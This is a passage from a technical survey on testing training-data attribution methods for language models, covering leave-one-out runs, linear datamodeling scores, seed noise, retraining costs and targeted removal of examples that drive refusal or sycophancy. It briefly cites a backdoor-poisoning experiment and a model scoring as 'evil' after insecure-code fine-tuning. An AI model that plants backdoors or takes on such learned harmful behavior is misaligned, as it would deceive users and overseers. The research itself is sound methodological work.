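
The rise of 7.9 includes the effect of shorter training, because these runs, unlike those of Paulo and colleagues, did not replace the training steps lost when examples were deleted. Comparing two methods that delete the same number of examples also avoids this problem, since both models then train for the same number of steps.

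Tests of general ability show when a behavior has become less common because the whole model has degraded. In one of Rosser and Lee's reruns, filtering seemed to work unusually well, but the run had failed to turn the base model into a proper assistant, and its scores on every other behavior were close to the base model's. Goodfire tested its filtered models on grade-school mathematics (GSM8K), instruction-following (IFEval) and refusal of harmless requests (XSTest), and found no loss. XSTest is especially relevant because a model can stop complying with harmful requests by refusing more requests of every kind.

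### Removing one example at a time

With enough runs, researchers can measure the effect of a single example. Li, Le and colleagues did this on GPT2-small with only 1,024 training sequences. Before computing any scores, they picked 50 sequences at random. For each of 50 seeds, they trained one model on all the data and 50 models each missing a different one of the chosen sequences, for a total of 2,550 runs.

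Within each seed, every run had the same starting weights and the same batches. The missing sequence left a batch of seven instead of eight, so no later example moved. The researchers also turned off dropout, which randomly disables parts of a network during training, and forced the software to use deterministic algorithms. They then measured the change in loss on each of 487 test passages and averaged it over the seeds:

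$$\overline{\Delta\ell}_{q,i}=\frac{1}{50}\sum_{s=1}^{50}\left[\ell_q(\theta_{-i}^{(s)})-\ell_q(\theta_{\text{full}}^{(s)})\right]$$

Here $\ell_q$ is the loss on passage $q$, and $\theta_{-i}^{(s)}$ is the model trained with seed $s$ and without sequence $i$. They also averaged the influence scores over the 50 full-data models.

For each passage, they compared the ranking of the 50 sequences by score with the ranking by measured effect. The average rank correlation was 0.397 for LoRIF and 0.365 for LoGRA, an earlier method that stores its projected gradients without the extra compression. The scores clearly contain information about single examples, but they recover only part of the ranking, even in this tightly controlled setting. Noise left in the measured effects may explain some of the shortfall. The published intervals, 0.385 to 0.408 for LoRIF, come from resampling the test passages,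 so they do not measure how much the result would vary with another 50 seeds.

The outcome here was loss on ordinary text, which varies smoothly and can show changes too small to appear in a refusal or sycophancy rate.

### Influence on the spread of runs

Averaging over seeds treats variation between runs as a nuisance. Mlodozeniec, Reid and colleagues (2025), in *Distributional Training Data Attribution*, argue that it is part of what the data determine. In their framework, a dataset defines a probability distribution over trained models, and each run draws one model from it. The influence of an example is the change in the distribution of a measured quantity when the example is removed:

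$$\mathrm{DistInf}(z_k)=\Delta\left(P_{\mathcal D}^{B}\,\middle\|\,P_{\mathcal D\setminus z_k}^{B}\right)$$

$P_{\mathcal D}^{B}$ is the distribution of behavior $B$ over runs on dataset $\mathcal D$, and $\Delta$ measures the difference between two such distributions. If $\Delta$ is the difference in means, this is the usual definition of influence. $\Delta$ can also be the change in variance, or the Wasserstein distance, which reflects how much probability has to move, and how far, to turn one distribution into the other.

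These definitions can select different examples. In a small curve-fitting task, the example with the largest Wasserstein influence was not the one with the largest effect on the mean. Removing it moved the mean only modestly but made the retrained models differ much more from one another. Mlodozeniec and colleagues also found images of handwritten digits that were predicted to change the variance greatly and the mean very little, and retraining confirmed the prediction.

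The same thing could happen with sycophancy, though they did not test assistants. Suppose that half of the runs on the full data produce a sycophancy rate of 10% and the other half 50%, while every run on the filtered data produces 30%. The means are identical, even though the deleted examples caused the runs to split into two groups. Reporting the result of every run would reveal the split. A more ordinary change in spread is harder to detect. Detecting a doubling of the standard deviation with 80% power takes nearly 20 runs per arm.

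Mlodozeniec and colleagues also give a new justification for influence functions by showing that, given long enough training, they approximate unrolled differentiation, which follows an example's effect through each training step. This holds even if the loss has no single best solution. The result supports using influence functions less strongly for runs as short as SFT and DPO.

Zhang, Deng and colleagues (2025) note in *Exploring Training Data Attribution under Limited Access Constraints* that the linear datamodeling score cannot evaluate attribution for a specific checkpoint. If a released model is unusual among the models its data could produce, retraining can show what the data typically produce without explaining why that model behaves as it does.

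### What scoring and retraining cost

Scoring the data often costs less than retraining the model. Goodfire spent about 12 H100-hours scoring 378,000 DPO pairs with its probe, or about $30 at $2.50 per hour for the H100, an Nvidia data-center GPU. Scoring with gradients took 128 H100-hours, or $320 at the same rate, and grading the pairs with GPT-5-mini cost $500.

The $30 does not include building the probe. To find suitable examples, Goodfire's researchers generated 8,000 harmful prompts and sampled 100 responses to each from two checkpoints, both with and without a formatting instruction. A language model then graded all 3.2 million responses. The probe is much cheaper only if someone has already done this work or needs it for another purpose.

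*Tulu 3* (2024) reports that DPO took 10 hours on 8 H100s for the 8B model, with about 271,000 preference pairs, and 19 hours on 64 H100s for the 70B model. Ettinger and colleagues report that the SFT stage of the 32B OLMo 3 Think model took 36 hours on 256 GPUs for each learning rate they tried.

Ettinger and colleagues don't report how many hours the 7B Instruct model's SFT took, but it used 3.4 billion training tokens. At the 7B model's pretraining speed of 7,700 tokens per second per GPU, that would take 123 H100-hours. The 32B model's SFT ran at about 70% of its pretraining speed, and the same slowdown would raise the 7B estimate to about 177 H100-hours. The table uses this higher estimate and a price of $2.50 per H100-hour. They use $2, which would lower every cost by a fifth.

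| Training stage | H100-hours per run | 10 runs | 50 runs | 100 runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tülu 3 8B, DPO | 80 | $2,000 | $10,000 | $20,000 |
| OLMo 3 7B Instruct, SFT | about 177 | $4,400 | $22,000 | $44,000 |
| Tülu 3 70B, DPO | 1,216 | $30,400 | $152,000 | $304,000 |
| OLMo 3 32B Think, SFT | 9,216 | $230,000 | $1.15 million | $2.3 million |

At these prices, the 14-run test costs $2,800 for DPO on the 8B model. Adding random removal as a third arm brings it to 21 runs and $4,200. Comparing three attribution methods at one removal size, with seven runs per arm, takes 35 runs and $7,000. Many research groups can afford that, but the same design on the 70B model costs more than $100,000. OLMo 3's 7B DPO run probably costs more than Tülu 3's, since it uses a similar number of pairs but allows sequences eight times as long.

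Other setups can take less compute. *Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings* (2024) reports about 30 GPU-hours per seed for SFT and 49 for DPO on a 7B Llama 2 model, using older A100 GPUs.

Evaluation used about 29% of the total compute for training and evaluation in *The Shape of the DPO Hyperparameter Landscape* (2026). For the smallest model, with 0.6 billion parameters, evaluation took 410 H100-hours and training took 234. Those evaluations covered many benchmarks, and a test of one behavior could be much smaller. But using a smaller model reduces the compute for training faster than the compute for judging its responses.

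### Cheap substitutes

LoRA, which freezes the model's weights and trains small matrices added to them, is a common way to save money. *Overlap, Unique and Conflict* (2026) reports training times of about 11 hours for SFT and 33 for DPO on a single H100, each with three passes over its data. For their study of seven behaviors, Rosser and Lee combined LoRA with a 1% sample of OLMo 3's SFT data, about 25,000 examples. This made it practical to retrain for many combinations of behavior, method and removal size.

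After the reduced training, a judge rated 49% of the model's responses as usable assistant answers, compared with 98% for the released SFT model and 14.5% for the base model. A removal test on this model therefore measures effects at an earlier, less complete stage of becoming an assistant. The results may still hold after full training, but the test cannot show whether they do.

Sampling also reduces the number of relevant examples, even when it preserves their proportion. A pattern found in 0.2% of the data appears only 50 times among 25,000 examples, and some behaviors need more than that. In the backdoor experiment by Li, Zhao and colleagues, about 80 poisoned examples were too few to produce the behavior. A behavior that depends on a rare pattern could therefore fail to appear in the sampled run, or appear there for some other reason.

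The best evidence for using smaller models comes from pretraining. Khaddaj, Engstrom and Mądry (2025), in *Small-to-Large Generalization*, trained language models of several sizes on ten datasets to test whether changing the dataset affected small and large models alike. Losses for a model with 57 million parameters generally correlated strongly with those for one with 760 million, though the smaller model used 175 times less compute. The correlation held even on some tests where the small models did no better than guessing. It was less reliable for the smallest model, which used 370 times less compute, and on two question-answering datasets, SQuAD and TriviaQA.

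Khaddaj and colleagues also computed attribution scores on small image classifiers and used them to predict how large ones would respond to changes in the training data. On ImageNet, scores from models a thousand times smaller were nearly as accurate as scores from the large models, with a linear datamodeling score of 0.19 instead of 0.21. Both numbers are low, partly because randomness in retraining limits how high they can go. The models could not be shrunk as far for choosing pretraining data, where the benefit began to decline once the small model used only about a quarter of the large model's compute.

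Zhang and colleagues found that a smaller or larger substitute model could approximate the scores well if it came from the same architecture family, but substitutes with a different architecture failed. Even untrained networks gave somewhat informative scores. These results are encouraging for scoring examples with less compute, but a useful ranking does not guarantee that deleting the examples will have the same effect on the substitute and the original model.

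None of these experiments tested refusal or sycophancy after post-training. The closest evidence, from the bad-advice models of Paulo and colleagues, is less favorable because the most influential examples differed between model families and sizes. This is compatible with the results of Khaddaj and colleagues, who mostly measured average loss after replacing whole datasets. Average loss can change similarly across model sizes even when the effects of individual examples differ. The strength of a behavior can also vary with model size. For example, the harmful compliance that Goodfire traced in OLMo 2 7B was stronger in the 32B model.

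Before relying on a substitute, a researcher can check that the behavior rises during the substitute's training by roughly as much as in the full model. The researcher can then repeat one removal and its random control at full scale. If the two results agree, substitute runs can narrow down the methods and removal sizes, leaving full-scale runs for the most important comparisons. A substitute run that finds no effect also needs to be repeated at full scale, because otherwise a method that works only on the full model would never be tested on it.

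## Retraining on random subsets and computing the linear datamodeling score

A removal test checks only the examples that a method ranks highest. To test all the scores together, researchers train models on random subsets of the dataset and check whether the scores predict which subsets produce more of the behavior. The linear datamodeling score (LDS) is the rank correlation between the predicted and measured results.

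The idea comes from work on image classifiers. In *Datamodels*, Ilyas, Park and colleagues (2022) predicted how a classifier trained on a given subset of the training images would respond to a particular test image. Their predictor, called a datamodel, assigns a weight to every training image and adds up the weights of the images in the subset. To fit the weights, they trained 300,000 small networks, each on a random half of the 50,000 training images in CIFAR-10, and measured how strongly each network favored the correct class over its closest competitor. For new random subsets, the predictions had a correlation above 0.99 with the average measured outcomes.

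Fitting a datamodel takes so many runs because it has a separate weight for every training example. Each CIFAR-10 network took 17 seconds to train on one GPU, but running Tülu 3's 8B DPO stage 300,000 times would cost about $60 million at the prices used earlier. In *TRAK*, Park, Georgiev and colleagues (2023) kept the random subsets but used them to check scores already produced by a method that needs less compute. They estimate that 100 to 500 models are enough for this check, far fewer than fitting a datamodel takes.

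### The procedure

The researcher draws $M$ random subsets, each with a fraction $\alpha$ of the training examples, and trains a model on each one from the same starting checkpoint. The predicted result for a subset is the sum of its examples' scores. The LDS compares these predictions with the measured behavior:

$$\mathrm{LDS}=\rho\left(\Big\{\sum_{i\in S_j}s_i\Big\}_{j=1}^{M},\ \big\{\bar B_j\big\}_{j=1}^{M}\right),\qquad \bar B_j=\frac{1}{R}\sum_{r=1}^{R}B\big(\theta(S_j,\xi_r)\big)$$

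Here $s_i$ is the score of example $i$, which is positive if the example supports the behavior. The model $\theta(S_j,\xi_r)$ is trained on subset $S_j$ with seed $\xi_r$, and $\bar B_j$ is the behavior averaged over $R$ such models. The function $\rho$ is Spearman's rank correlation, which is 1 when the two rankings are identical and around 0 when they are unrelated.

The fraction $\alpha$ is usually 0.5, and $M$ is often between 50 and 100. *Taming Hyperparameter Sensitivity in Data Attribution* (Wang, Deng and colleagues, 2025) used 50 retrained models. *Training Data Attribution via Approximate Unrolled Differentiation* (Bae, Lin and colleagues, 2024) used 100 subsets, with 5 to 100 runs on each.

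A made-up dataset of six examples illustrates the arithmetic. A method gives examples 1 to 6 refusal scores of 4, 3, 1, 0, −1 and −2. A researcher trains a model on each of five subsets of three examples and measures how often each model refuses.

| Examples kept | Sum of scores | Measured refusal rate | Predicted rank | Measured rank | Squared difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 2, 3 | 8 | 62% | 1 | 1 | 0 |
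| 1, 2, 6 | 5 | 55% | 2 | 3 | 1 |
| 1, 4, 5 | 3 | 57% | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| 2, 4, 6 | 1 | 41% | 4 | 5 | 1 |
| 3, 5, 6 | −2 | 44% | 5 | 4 | 1 |

The squared differences between the ranks add up to 4, so

$$\mathrm{LDS}=1-\frac{6\sum_j d_j^2}{M(M^2-1)}=1-\frac{6\times4}{5\times24}=0.8$$

A random ordering of five subsets would score at least that high one time in 15. The two mistakes involve gaps of only 2 and 3 points. If runs on identical data vary with a standard deviation of 3 points, the difference between two runs has a standard deviation of 4.2 points, so noise alone could have produced both mistakes.

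Every subset is the same size, so all the models train on the same amount of data and the comparison needs no separate random-removal control. Researchers can also reuse the models, because a new attribution method changes only the predictions and a new behavior needs only a new evaluation. For example, a hundred models trained on random halves could test ten methods on both refusal and sycophancy.

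Because the subsets are equal in size, the LDS also cannot detect a constant added to every score. Adding 3 to every score in the example would raise every prediction by 9 and leave the LDS at 0.8, but all the scores would then be positive, as if no example weakened refusal. Doubling the scores would not change the LDS either. A high LDS therefore shows that a method orders the subsets well, but not that an example with a positive score supports the behavior or that the predicted effect is the right size.

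Using ranks helps with behavior rates, which flatten out as they approach 0% or 100%, because the scores only have to predict something that rises and falls with the rate, not the rate itself.

### One behavior rate instead of thousands of losses

In published tests, the behavior is usually the loss on a test example. Researchers compute a separate LDS for each example and report the average, which covers up to 2,000 examples in the study by Bae and colleagues. A refusal rate gives one number per model, so the test is a single correlation over $M$ points.

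A standard approximation for the uncertainty of a correlation $r$ first transforms it to a scale on which the error is roughly normal:

$$z=\tfrac12\ln\frac{1+r}{1-r},\qquad \mathrm{SE}(z)\approx\frac{1}{\sqrt{M-3}}$$

With 50 subsets and an LDS of 0.3, $z$ is 0.31 and its 95% interval extends 0.29 in each direction. Converting back gives an interval for the LDS of about 0.02 to 0.53.

| Subsets | 95% interval around an LDS of 0.3 |
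|---|---|
| 50 | 0.02 to 0.53 |
| 100 | 0.11 to 0.47 |
| 500 | 0.22 to 0.38 |

The intervals for a rank correlation are slightly wider. It takes about 85 subsets to have an 80% chance of distinguishing a true LDS of 0.3 from zero. Distinguishing a method with an LDS of 0.3 from one with an LDS of 0.2 is harder, but it helps to test both on the same models and resample the subsets to get an interval for the difference.

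An average over thousands of test losses is steadier, but less so than if their errors were independent. *Efficient and Accurate Causal Validation of Training Data Attribution* (2026) points out that one training run supplies the results for every test example, so their errors are correlated. If one model turns out unusually well, many of its losses will be low together. In the *LoRIF* tests on GPT2-small, Li and colleagues report an LDS of 0.343 with a margin of 0.012. That margin again reflects only the choice of test passages, not the choice of random subsets.

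A continuous measure makes small changes easier to detect than yes-or-no verdicts do. Ilyas and colleagues chose a margin over correctness partly because correctness discards information about the model's confidence. For refusal, *Symbolic Mechanistic Data Attribution* (2026) uses the log-probability that Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct begins its response with "I can't". About 88% of the refusals in a labeled set of 11,000 prompts begin this way. A researcher could average this measure over prompts or compute an LDS for each prompt.

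However, the measure is an imperfect guide to refusal. On a balanced sample, a refused prompt had a higher value than an answered one only 76% of the time. Training on some subsets could also change how the model words its refusals without changing how often it refuses. An LDS based on the log-probability would then partly test whether the scores predict wording.

### The ceiling set by seed noise

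Even perfect scores cannot predict differences that come from the seed. Let $\tau$ be the standard deviation of the true behavior rate across subsets, after averaging over all possible seeds, and let $\sigma$ be the standard deviation between runs on the same subset, including evaluation noise. With $R$ runs per subset, the measured averages have variance $\tau^2+\sigma^2/R$. Perfect predictions vary with the true rates and are unrelated to the noise, so their correlation with the measurements is

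$$\rho_{\max}=\frac{\tau^2}{\tau\sqrt{\tau^2+\sigma^2/R}}=\frac{\tau}{\sqrt{\tau^2+\sigma^2/R}}$$

If the subsets truly differ by 2 points and the noise is 3 points, the ceiling with one run per subset is $2/\sqrt{4+9}$, or about 0.55. It rises to 0.69 with two runs, 0.83 with five and 0.90 with ten. These ceilings are for ordinary correlation, and those for rank correlation are about 0.01 to 0.02 lower.

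An LDS of 0.3 therefore suggests that the scores have a correlation of about 0.54 with the true rates if the ceiling is 0.55, but only 0.33 if the ceiling is 0.90. To estimate the ceiling, a researcher can train two models with different seeds on each subset and correlate the two sets of results. That correlation estimates $\tau^2/(\tau^2+\sigma^2)$, whose square root is the ceiling for one run per subset.

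Extra runs can repeat existing subsets or train on new ones. Suppose 100 runs are available, the ceiling is as above, and the scores have a correlation of 0.5 with the true rates. One run on each of 100 subsets gives an expected LDS of about 0.28, which is 2.8 standard errors above zero. Five runs on each of 20 subsets gives a higher expected LDS, about 0.42, but only 1.8 standard errors above zero. New subsets are therefore better for testing whether the scores predict the true rates at all, though some repeats are still needed to estimate the ceiling.

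The scores can be noisy too. Methods that compress gradients by random projection give slightly different scores each time, so *Efficient and Accurate Causal Validation* describes averaging the scores from several independent copies of the method. Without averaging, an unlucky projection may lower a method's LDS.

### When random halves barely differ

The ceiling depends heavily on $\tau$, which can be tiny for a behavior that many examples support. Imagine that $K$ examples contribute equally to a 20-point rise in sycophancy, about the size of the rise during OLMo 3's preference tuning, and that they make up a small part of the dataset. A random half contains about $K/2$ of them, with a standard deviation of $\sqrt K/2$. If their effects add up, the spread between random halves is

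$$\tau\approx\frac{20}{K}\times\frac{\sqrt K}{2}=\frac{10}{\sqrt K}\ \text{points}$$

The spread would be 2 points, as in the ceiling calculation, only if the whole rise came from about 25 examples. With 10,000 supporting examples, nearly every random half contains between 4,900 and 5,100 of them, and the spread is 0.1 points. With one run per subset, even perfect scores would then reach a correlation of only 0.03, and raising that ceiling to 0.5 would take 300 runs per subset. An LDS near zero in such a test would give almost no information about whether the scores are accurate.

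Smaller subsets vary more in composition. A random tenth of the data contains about 1,000 of the 10,000 supporting examples, with a standard deviation of 30, or 3%, compared with 1% for a random half. If the rate depends on the share of supporting examples rather than their number, the spread in the rate rises from 0.2 points to 0.6. If each example instead adds a fixed amount, the spread shrinks, because the number of supporting examples varies most when $\alpha$ is 0.5. A smaller $\alpha$ therefore helps most when the supporting examples are so plentiful that half of them produce nearly the full behavior.

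If a model is trained on only a tenth of the data, the run may be too short to produce the behavior, and the scores, which usually come from a model trained on all the data, have to predict a much larger change. Ilyas and colleagues fitted datamodels at four values of $\alpha$ from 10% to 75% and found that the most useful value depended on the setting. They also trained five times as many CIFAR-10 networks on random tenths as on random halves.

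Sampling whole data sources can make a much larger difference. A preference dataset often combines prompts from many collections, and examples with similar effects may come from the same few collections. Suppose that five of 20 sources each contribute 4 points to the behavior, and that a coin flip decides whether to include each source. The spread is then $4\sqrt5/2$, or about 4.5 points, and the ceiling is 0.83 even with one run per subset.

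This design tests only the total score of each source, so a method could do well even if it ranked the examples within each source at random. The subsets also differ in size, so the number of examples in a subset may predict the behavior by itself. One can check this by giving every example a score of 1 and computing the LDS of those scores. An attribution method should have a clearly higher LDS than this baseline.

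When the number of training steps is fixed, the model sees each example fewer times if the subset is larger. Heidari, Arefin and colleagues (2026), in *Tensor Network Datamodels for Training Data Attribution*, accepted this in their controlled experiments, which included or excluded whole groups of examples.

### What a sum of scores cannot express

Adding up scores assumes that an example has the same effect whichever other examples are present. Park and colleagues built this assumption into the LDS because nearly all attribution methods already make it. Influence functions make it implicitly by using a linear approximation to the effect of reweighting the data.

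Heidari and colleagues illustrate the problem with four groups of training examples. Groups 1 and 2 both teach one fact, and groups 3 and 4 both teach another. The model needs both facts to answer a question, so it succeeds only if it has trained on at least one group from each pair. With $z_i=1$ when group $i$ is in the data and 0 otherwise, the outcome is

$$v=(z_1+z_2-z_1z_2)(z_3+z_4-z_3z_4)$$

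Removing any one group changes nothing, because the model can learn the same fact from its partner. Removing groups 1 and 2 together reduces the outcome from 1 to 0. Scores based on removing one group at a time would all be zero, so their sum would wrongly predict that removing the pair has no effect. Positive scores would predict the drop from removing the pair, but they would also wrongly predict a drop from removing either group alone.

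An LDS test using random halves of these data would go wrong whatever the scores. Keeping two of the four groups gives six possible halves. The model fails with groups 1 and 2 or with groups 3 and 4, and it succeeds with the other four halves. Each half has the same outcome as the half made up of the other two groups, and the predictions for the two add up to the total of all four scores. The average prediction is therefore the same for failures and successes. Over all six halves, the rank correlation is exactly zero, or undefined if every prediction is equal.

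The result is different when a coin flip decides whether to include each group. Larger subsets are then more likely to contain both facts, so equal positive scores reach an ordinary correlation of 0.76 with the outcome. The scores still cannot represent the pairs, and they correlate with the outcome only because they track the amount of data.

Assuming additivity reduces accuracy more on some tasks than on others. Heidari and colleagues trained small transformers on a reasoning task they had designed to contain strong interactions. It had 24 groups of examples, in which three interchangeable groups taught each of two necessary relations. A linear datamodel fitted to 1,024 subsets had a prediction error equal to 67% of the variance in the outcomes, compared with 7% for their best model, which can represent combinations of groups. When they fine-tuned Qwen2-7B on facts about sports and music,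 the linear datamodel explained 58% of the variance on new subsets, compared with 67% for one of their models and 73% for an ensemble. On a news-classification task, their models improved attribution only slightly.

DPO gives another reason to expect interactions, because its weight on a preference pair falls as the model learns from similar pairs. The limit applies to any method that computes scores once and then adds them up. Heidari and colleagues note that recomputing the scores after each change to the data could avoid it, but would take much more computation.

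### Published values for instruction and safety data

The most relevant published LDS values come from SFT. In *Enhancing Training Data Attribution with Representational Optimization*, Sun, Liu and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned Qwen2.5-0.5B on 100 random subsets of each of four datasets. FLAN covers 66 language tasks, Alpaca contains instructions with responses from an OpenAI model, Tulu combines 12 instruction sources, and SafeRLHF labels each response as safe or unsafe. They used the loss on each test response as the outcome and averaged the LDS over the responses.

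| Method | FLAN | Alpaca | Tulu | SafeRLHF |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TracIn | 0.15 | 0.09 | 0.11 | 0.11 |
| LESS | 0.16 | 0.10 | 0.13 | 0.26 |
| LoGRA | 0.20 | 0.12 | 0.15 | 0.27 |
| TF-IDF (word overlap) | 0.03 | 0.07 | 0.05 | 0.25 |
| GTE-Small (text similarity) | 0.01 | 0.02 | 0.01 | 0.27 |
| AirRep | 0.21 | 0.23 | 0.15 | 0.46 |

On the three instruction datasets, the gradient methods were clearly better than text similarity, though none scored above 0.20. On the safety data, GTE-Small matched LoGRA without using any information about the trained model, possibly because safe and unsafe responses are easy to tell apart by their text. GTE-Small's top-ranked example had the same safety label as the test response 91% of the time, compared with 83% for LoGRA. Random subsets contain slightly different proportions of safe and unsafe responses, and these proportions alone may predict part of the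 change in loss. A method could therefore get a good LDS on safety data by sorting examples by type, without identifying which examples of that type have the largest effects.

AirRep, the method Sun and colleagues introduce, learns directly from retraining results. They fine-tuned the small model on 10,000 subsets of 1,000 examples and trained a text encoder to predict which subsets would lower the loss on a given test response. This training used no examples from the test datasets. AirRep also gives more weight to the examples in a subset with the strongest predicted effects, rather than using a plain sum. With a plain average, its mean LDS over the four datasets fell from 0.26 to 0.20. Adding similar weighting to LoGRA without further training made little difference. AirRep's better results therefore depend on learning both the encoder and the weighting from retrained models.

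These values are not directly comparable with an LDS for a behavior rate, because each value averages many correlations with individual losses, while the LDS for a behavior rate is one correlation with an average rate. They also have no reported noise ceiling, so it is hard to tell how much of the gap below 1 comes from the methods and how much from variation between seeds.

At larger scales, researchers have used tests that need less compute. Li and colleagues considered retraining on many subsets infeasible for OLMo 3 7B and for Apertus 70B, whose SFT dataset has 3.8 million examples. Instead, they took one more training step on the examples that a method ranked highest and measured how much the probability of the target response rose. On OLMo 3 7B, it rose 0.99% for LoRIF in its best setting and 0.55% for LoGRA. However, the clothing-image experiment showed that the effect of a single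 step can poorly predict the effect of a full run. On GPT2-small, where Li and colleagues could compute an LDS, EK-FAC scored 0.39, LoRIF 0.34, LoGRA 0.31, plain gradient similarity 0.06 and activation similarity 0.01.

No one appears to have published an LDS for a refusal rate or a sycophancy rate. For a model the size of Tülu 3 8B, a DPO run on half of the data takes about 40 H100-hours, or $100, so 100 subsets with one run each would cost a manageable $10,000 or so. The harder problem is likely to be that these rates differ little between models trained on different random halves. A pilot with two runs on each of a few dozen subsets would roughly indicate whether the differences are large enough to continue.

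### Tuning a method without retraining

An LDS also depends on a method's settings. Wang and colleagues varied the settings of several common methods on image classifiers and GPT-2 and found that small changes could greatly alter the results. For one version of influence functions, raising the regularization, a constant that stabilizes the inverse of $\mathbf H$, from 0.0001 to 0.01 tripled the LDS. The best settings differed between datasets and models and depended on one another. For example, reducing gradient compression improved TRAK only when the regularization was high enough.

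Trying many settings and reporting the highest LDS will overstate how well the method works, because some settings will fit the noise in the subsets used to compute it. Choosing the settings on one group of subsets and reporting the LDS on another avoids this but requires more training runs.

Wang and colleagues propose a way to choose the regularization strength without retraining. They replace the LDS with an ordinary correlation over all possible subsets, which is easier to analyze. As the regularization increases, this correlation typically rises to a single peak and then falls. They use this pattern to derive a quantity that indicates where the peak should be, using only the original model and its gradients. The procedure worked well for several versions of influence functions on standard benchmarks.

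In *Learning to Weight Parameters for Training Data Attribution*, Li, Le and colleagues (2025) instead tune how much each part of the network contributes to the scores. They treat a method's own top-ranked examples as correct and adjust these contributions so that those examples stand out more from the rest, updating the ranking as they go. This improved attribution for image and text models, but it relies on the initial ranking being at least partly right. If a method starts by selecting examples that only resemble sycophancy, the tuning could reinforce that mistake.

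### A low LDS with the right examples at the top

A method can find exactly the right examples and still have a low LDS, because small errors accumulate over a large dataset. Suppose 25 of 260,000 preference pairs produce a 20-point rise, each contributing 0.8 points, and a method's scores are correct except for independent random errors with a standard deviation of 0.02 points. The 25 examples would score far above all the others. But across random halves of the data, the summed errors would have a standard deviation of about 5 points, compared with 2 points for the true effects. The predictions would correlate at only 0.37 with the true rates. With seed noise of 3 points and one run per subset, the expected LDS would be about 0.2.

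Sun and colleagues similarly found that, in their scores, each test response depended on a few training examples and the rest mostly added noise. When a small group of examples causes a behavior, deleting that group and retraining is a more sensitive test than retraining on random subsets.

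## Removing the top-attributed examples and retraining

In targeted removal, researchers delete the examples that an attribution method ranks highest for a behavior, repeat the training stage without them, and measure the behavior again. Retraining on random subsets rarely shows what happens when all of these examples are gone, because a random half of the data nearly always keeps some of them.

### The procedure

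The researcher scores every example in the training stage and sorts them by score. Before any retraining, they fix several removal sizes, such as 0.3%, 1%, 3% and 10% of the data. For 260,000 preference pairs, these are 780, 2,600, 7,800 and 26,000 pairs. The wide range covers behaviors that depend on anywhere from a few hundred pairs to tens of thousands. Trying four sizes and reporting only the best result can raise the risk of a false alarm from 5% to nearly 20%.

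For each size $k$, the researcher deletes the top $k$ examples, restarts from the original checkpoint with the original settings, and trains several models with different seeds. An equal number of runs each delete $k$ random examples. The effect of the ranking is the difference between the two averages:

$$E(k)=\bar R\big(\mathcal D\setminus S^{k}_{\text{rand}}\big)-\bar R\big(\mathcal D\setminus S^{k}_{\text{top}}\big)$$

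Here $\bar R$ is the average behavior rate over the runs, and a positive $E(k)$ means deleting the top examples lowered the rate more than deleting random ones did. Testing four deletion sizes with seven runs per arm takes 56 runs, plus seven on the full data. For Tülu 3's 8B DPO stage, these 63 runs would cost about $12,600 at the prices used earlier.

The last step is to plot the behavior rate against the number of examples removed, with one curve for each kind of removal. If a few hundred pairs cause the behavior, the top-removal curve drops sharply at the smallest sizes and then levels off. If thousands of pairs each contribute a little, the curves separate slowly. Very large removals are a weak test of the ranking because the two deleted sets overlap, sharing about half their examples when each contains half the data.

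Some studies also delete the lowest-scored examples. *From Behavior to Provenance* (2026), which traces the behavior of models for tabular data to their synthetic pretraining tasks, calls scores faithful if deleting the top tasks has a larger effect than deleting the bottom ones. Scores can meet this condition even when the top tasks matter no more than random ones, as long as the bottom tasks matter less. Comparing both deletions with a random deletion shows which end of the ranking is informative.

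### Brittleness tests on image classifiers

The procedure comes from "brittleness" tests, which measure how many training images can be removed before a classifier misclassifies a particular test image. Ilyas and colleagues ran such tests on CIFAR-10, using their datamodels to choose which images to remove. They removed the top 10, 20, 40 and so on, retrained each time, and interpolated to estimate how many removals would flip the prediction. They then removed 20% more images than estimated and retrained to check the result. The prediction flipped for over 90% of the 300 test images.

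By this estimate, removing 250 or fewer of the 50,000 training images was enough for about half of those test images, and removing fewer than 40 was enough for a fifth. The best alternative method needed more than 600 to flip the same share. A successful removal sets only an upper limit on the number needed, because a better method might find a smaller group.

*A Bayesian Information-Theoretic Approach to Data Attribution* (Tailor, Felicioni and Ciosek, 2026) uses a version of the usual protocol, which it credits to *A Simple and Efficient Baseline for Data Attribution on Images* (Singla, Sandoval-Segura and colleagues, 2023). Tailor and colleagues choose 100 test images that the model classifies correctly. For each image, they delete the training examples that a method ranks highest, retrain from scratch, and check whether the retrained model misclassifies that image. They delete only training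 images with the same label as the test image, because some methods favor same-label images in general. A comparable precaution for refusal would be to draw both the top-ranked and the random pairs from harmful requests.

Tailor and colleagues stop testing an image at larger removal sizes once it has flipped, so a flip caused by seed noise stays in the count, which can only rise as more examples are removed. Measuring a behavior rate separately at each removal size avoids this. It also takes fewer runs, because all the test prompts share one ranking and one set of retrained models, whereas each test image needs its own ranking and models.

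Researchers have since applied the test to language models. *Data Attribution in Large Language Models via Bidirectional Gradient Optimization* (2026) describes removing the top-attributed examples for a piece of generated text and retraining with identical settings. Removing the examples chosen by its method, DABGO, raised the loss on that text more than removing those chosen by two other attribution methods or by BM25, a keyword search.

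### Deletion, selection and swapping

Deletion is one of several changes a researcher can make to the same group of top-ranked examples.

| Change to the data | What it tests | Main limitation |
|---|---|---|
| Delete the top examples | Whether the behavior needed them | Other examples may teach the same thing |
| Train only on the top examples | Whether they are enough to produce the behavior | The model also loses everything else in the data |
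| Add them to data that lacks them | Whether they produce the behavior in a new setting | The result depends on the other data |
| Swap chosen and rejected responses | Whether the opposite preference weakens the behavior | The swapped pairs teach something new |
| Delete a whole source | Whether the behavior needed that source | The ranking within the source goes untested |

A group can be enough to produce a behavior without being necessary for it, if another group teaches the same thing.

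Training only on top-ranked examples can strengthen a behavior more than training on the full dataset. On an insecure-code dataset used by Kowal and colleagues, Qwen2.5-7B had an "evil" score of about 1% after training on the full data and about 10% after training on a high-influence subset. However, half of each dataset was harmless, and selecting the top examples removed much of that half, which may itself have raised the score. Comparing the subset with a random sample of equal size from the harmful half would separate this effect from that of the influence ranking.

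An attribution method can do well in removal tests but still choose poor examples to train on. Tailor and colleagues trained an image classifier on only 500 CIFAR-10 images. Its accuracy was 30.8% with random images, 23.2% with the images EK-FAC ranked highest, and 15.7% with those TRAK ranked highest, although TRAK was one of the strongest methods in their CIFAR-10 removal test. Much of the shortfall arose because the rankings favored some classes over others. With chat data, a similar imbalance could select examples of sycophancy but too few ordinary conversations to train a usable assistant.

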